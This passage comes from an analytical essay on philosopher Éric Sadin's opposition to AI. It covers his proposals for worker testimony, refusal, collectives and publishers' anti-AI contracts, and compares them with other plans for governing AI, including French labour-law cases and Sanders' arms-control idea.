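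The criticism is a little too harsh on the GDPR, which also puts duties on companies that apply whether or not anyone complains. In the SCHUFA case, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The AI Act relies much more on such duties. Still, these scholars and Sadin both suspect that giving each person a few rights does little about a system that sorts everyone. The scholars want lawmakers to put heavier duties on companies, whereas Sadin thinks it naive to count on lawmakers. For hiring, the scholars' answer looks more practical, because an applicant who refuses to be scored usually loses the chance of the job.

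## What does he propose instead, and how does it differ from other plans for governing AI?

Since 2020 Sadin has asked people to describe what AI does where they work and to refuse the systems they find degrading. He later added local collectives, a public meeting in Paris and a list of fourteen points.

### From testimony to fourteen points

In his July 2020 interview with Carmona, Sadin said that the evangelists of automation never rest, while everyone else seems apathetic. He wanted people to contradict the industry's claims with testimony from places where the systems are already in use, such as workplaces, schools and hospitals, and to reject any system they consider an offence to their integrity and dignity. He did not say who would collect the testimony, or what a nurse should do if her hospital keeps using software she has rejected.

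Testimony may be useful because the managers who buy software hear about it mainly from the people selling it. In A contretemps, Sébastien Navarro describes a groundskeeper in his village who was enjoying planning the educational panels for a future arboretum. His superior told him to drop it because AI would do the job faster and much better. The village will still get its panels, perhaps good ones, but the groundskeeper's loss of work he enjoyed won't appear in any budget. Speaking out can be risky, though. Most French schools and hospitals are public, and their staff have a duty of restraint when they talk about their work, so a union can speak more freely.

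*Faire sécession* (2021) is about what people can build for themselves. The Spanish edition has a milder title, *Hacer disidencia*, which means roughly "to dissent". Reporting on that edition for *Página/12*, Yaccar (2023) wrote that Sadin thinks people have reduced politics to voting and venting "pathologically" on social media. Sadin describes them as exhausted by hard living conditions and technology, but he also blames their "indolence" in not defending what earlier generations had won. According to the publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, he wants readers to criticise talk that serves private interests, end unfair situations and found many collectives where people can experiment.

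His latest book suggests what such a collective might be like. Sadin admires William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, who thought that craftwork in small groups let people develop their talents and complement one another's skills. Opening such a workshop requires no new law, but it suits people who have a trade or savings. The warehouse employee whose work is directed by signals can probably least afford to leave a job.

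The counter-summit of 10 February 2025 was more public. That day, the French presidency hosted technology executives and heads of state at the Grand Palais in Paris for the official AI summit. In the afternoon, Sadin and the Syndicat National des Journalistes, a journalists' union, held their own meeting, "For a humanism of our time", at the nearby Théâtre de la Concorde. A statement by Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of artists' and authors' unions, lists seven themes: environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. Nineteen organisations signed the statement, including associations of translators, screenwriters, composers and photographers. They objected to the plundering of their works and to increasingly insecure employment.

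Sadin told Libération that the speakers included employees from the private and public sectors, journalists and people from the cultural professions. In his view, they showed how employers treat human beings as just an item in the accounts. The event drew a crowd, and he called it a world first. Yet four of the seven themes concerned the media and the arts, and none was specifically about warehouses or recruitment, the subjects of his best-known examples. Writers and journalists have good reason to protest, but they can get a hearing more easily than most workers.

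He admitted to the newspaper that afterwards "the soufflé fell". He said this was why he ended *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* with a practical guide of seven demands he considers non-negotiable and seven types of action. He did not go through them in the interview. The conclusion fills about 15 of the Argentine edition's 280 pages, roughly one page per point, so it can hardly be a detailed plan. In October 2025 he thought people had two or three years left to assert themselves before automation became irreversible.

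His most concrete proposal is a more recent appeal to writers, publishers and translators, which he launched at the Guadalajara book fair in Mexico in late 2026. Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026) describes the plan. Publishers would invest jointly in software that detects artificial text, and their contracts would forbid authors to write with AI. They would certify that a human wrote each book, and would extend these guarantees to translations of literature and the humanities. Sadin also wants an international organisation of writers who reject automation, which would meet every year. This would address the weakness of the counter-summit, which lasted only one afternoon.

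The appeal allows authors to use AI for research as long as it does not write the text. This is a sensible compromise, but it is hard to reconcile with what Sadin told Fontevecchia weeks earlier, that nobody can be an anti-capitalist and then use ChatGPT. The rule will also be hard to enforce, because an author who asks a chatbot to summarise ten articles for research may then paste two of its sentences into a chapter. Detection software misses some AI-written text and flags some human writing, and a false accusation could ruin a career.

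### Which of these demands need a law?

Unlike testimony, collectives and the Guadalajara appeal, the outright ban that Sadin wishes people had demanded in 2022 would need new legislation. In *Eric Sadin*, an El País interview by Verdú (2026), he confirmed that he thinks generative AI should have been banned "from the beginning".

He may be expressing regret rather than making a proposal. He would then not have to rely on legislators he distrusts, but he would have only local measures against what he considers a civilisational catastrophe.

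Refusal is harder to classify. A single employee who refuses to use the employer's software risks being disciplined or dismissed, so in practice refusal usually has to be collective. One example of how this can work is an order that the court in Nanterre, just outside Paris, issued on 14 February 2025, four days after the counter-summit.

In January 2024, a company told its works council, the staff's elected representatives, that it planned to introduce several new software tools that used AI. It later opened a formal consultation, but employees began using some of the tools in a pilot phase before the council had given its opinion. The council went to court, where the company argued that it was only experimenting. The judge held that the pilot was already a first stage of the rollout and ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over, with a financial penalty if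 it did not.

The council relied on law throughout. French law requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult the works council before they introduce new technology. The council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert, and the employer pays most of the expert's fee. Without these rules, the staff could have complained about the pilot, but no judge would have stopped it. The law alone was not enough, though, since somebody on the council had to be willing to take their own employer to court.

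The staff gained time but not a veto, because a works council's opinion is only advisory. Once the council has given it, the employer may go ahead even if the council objects. Still, a consultation is close to what Sadin asked for in 2020, since employees say what a system does to their work and management has to listen before it decides.

He could fairly reply that this was not AI regulation. French lawmakers introduced the duty to consult on new technology in 1982, as part of reforms that strengthened employees' rights, and didn't write it for the AI economy. So his complaint about today's digital laws could be correct even though an older labour law helped these workers. But his remarks about regulation don't distinguish between the two kinds of law, and a union that took them literally might neglect its best tool.

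Workers can also win without going to court. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from making writers use it. The writers needed no new law, though American labour law protects the right to strike and the union can enforce the contract. The strike is the nearest precedent for the Guadalajara appeal, but it suggests that the appeal lacks leverage. Screenwriters could stop production, while novelists who stopped writing would mostly hurt themselves, so Sadin depends on publishers agreeing that human authorship is worth paying for.

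### Three other plans

Many other people want to restrain AI, and not all of them put regulation first. The following plans differ from Sadin's mainly in who would act.

| Plan | Who acts | By what means | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Éric Sadin | Workers, writers and citizens | Testimony, refusal, local collectives | To keep people using their own judgement and creativity |
| Hiatus coalition | Campaign groups | Public opposition and pressure for limits on AI | To put human, social and environmental rights first |
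| Anne Alombert | Lawmakers, teachers and designers | Regulation, education, alternative technologies | To have digital tools that support thought |
| Bernie Sanders | Governments acting together | Rules modelled on arms control | To keep a dangerous technology within agreed limits |

Hiatus's position is the closest to Sadin's. This coalition of French civil-society groups, including the digital-rights organisation La Quadrature du Net, published its manifesto a few days before the Paris summit. The coalition aimed to resist the mass deployment of AI, and demanded democratic control of the technology and drastic limits on its use. Sadin would agree with most of this. His publisher, L'échappée, likewise complains that no society chose automation democratically and that it comes from engineers' views and the technology industry's ambition.

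But the groups in Hiatus use the law as well as refusal. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to strike down an algorithm that the family-benefits agency used to decide whose claims to check. They relied partly on the GDPR. A single mother on benefits can't refuse to be scored, because she does not control the software and needs the money. The job applicant who faces a hiring program is in much the same position, and for both a lawsuit looks far more promising than abstention.

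Anne Alombert, a French philosopher who teaches at the University of Paris 8, disagrees with Sadin more fundamentally. She shares his worry about what text generators do to people's minds, but she draws on the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that technology can be both a poison and a remedy. Stiegler also called human memory "organological". An interview in La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) explains that this means memory does not depend on a biological organ alone. People also remember with notebooks, books and archives. On this view, the human mind has never been free of technology, and what matters is which tools people think with and who designs them.

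Alombert therefore sees a use for the state that Sadin does not. She has argued, for example, for "algorithmic pluralism", which would require the large social networks to let users choose other providers' recommendation systems. Lawmakers would have to force the networks to do this, because they make money from their own systems. Schools would teach pupils how the technology works, and designers would build tools that help groups think together. Her plan is optimistic, because it depends on all of this happening before people get into the habit of using the big companies' products.

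Sadin's own views leave room for some outside aids to learning. He told Fontevecchia that learning to write is essential for forming thought, and writing is itself a technology. Even the nightingales in his fable have to learn their songs by listening to their elders. He objects to devices that do the thinking or singing instead of the learner. Alombert would probably accept that distinction, and it would make a reasonable test for software in schools, allowing a program that asks a pupil to defend her argument but not one that writes the essay for her. But a ministry, or at least a school, would have to apply the test, and this again requires enforceable rules.

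Bernie Sanders, the left-wing American senator, called in September 2026 for rules on AI modelled on arms control. Under arms control, rival states accept limits on their weapons and check that the others respect them, for instance by inspecting sites and counting missiles. The idea is attractive because no country wants to limit its own AI development while its rivals continue theirs. Refusal by the staff of a school or a newspaper doesn't address this problem, because laboratories in California and China would continue as before even if every publisher in Paris signed the Guadalajara appeal.

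The two men also fear different things. Arms control is meant for dangers on the scale of weapons, whereas Sadin told Verdú that worrying about a supreme machine intelligence like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, is adolescent thinking, and that human laziness is the real threat. A treaty could limit the most powerful systems and leave the hiring program and the village's arboretum panels untouched. People could refuse AI in a thousand workplaces without making a dangerous model any safer. The plans are compatible, although Sadin would expect little of the politicians who had to negotiate the treaty. He dismisses the Skynet scenario too quickly, since AI could cause disasters even if it had no goal of ruling anyone.

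### Can he mobilise the people he describes?

Navarro suspects that Sadin no longer believes in his own closing demands, and himself thinks everything is moving too fast and has gone too far. Sadin has not replied to him directly, but he has since travelled to Mexico to ask publishers for contract clauses, which suggests he has not given up. This does not settle what he believes, because people often campaign for things they do not expect to win.

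The introduction to the book supports Navarro. In it, Sadin rules out any return except at the periphery, predicts that the loss will keep growing, and leaves only a "minimal margin" for hope. A reader who accepts this has a reason to protect whatever can still be protected, but little reason to expect a list of seven actions to change society.

Ramón Besonías, a Spanish teacher who writes a newsletter, thinks the problem is how Sadin sees people. In *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round* (2026), he accuses Sadin of a certain determinism that casts people as passive victims of the structures around them. He argues that belief in the inevitable paralyses the will. He also finds Sadin one-sided about progress, which brought better medicine, food and working conditions as well as dependence. Without it, Besonías suggests, a Sadin born into a working-class family might be working twelve hours a day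 in a mine instead of writing philosophy.

His best evidence comes from his own classroom. Teenagers who were absorbed in their phones a few hours earlier pay attention and think when a teacher motivates them, so he concludes that they are selective, not stupid. He would rather people learn to use AI for their own and others' good than complain about it. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at home, but it is less helpful to the warehouse employee, who didn't choose the system and can't put it to a better use.

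The charge of determinism is partly unfair. Sadin told Carmona that people should become more active the more others count on taking away their power to act, and he has long attacked the industry for presenting its products as inevitable. But he also writes that the loss of human faculties can only grow, which presents his own forecast as inevitable and is hard to reconcile with his criticism of the industry.

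His history of comfort has the same weakness. He writes that after decades of union struggles, workers had better housing, higher pay and paid holidays, and in return came to accept the "amputation" of their abilities. In France, though, Parliament passed the law on paid holidays in June 1936, within weeks of about two million workers going on strike, many of them occupying their factories. Most of them presumably wanted an easier life, as people who use ChatGPT do now, and wanting it did not make them passive.
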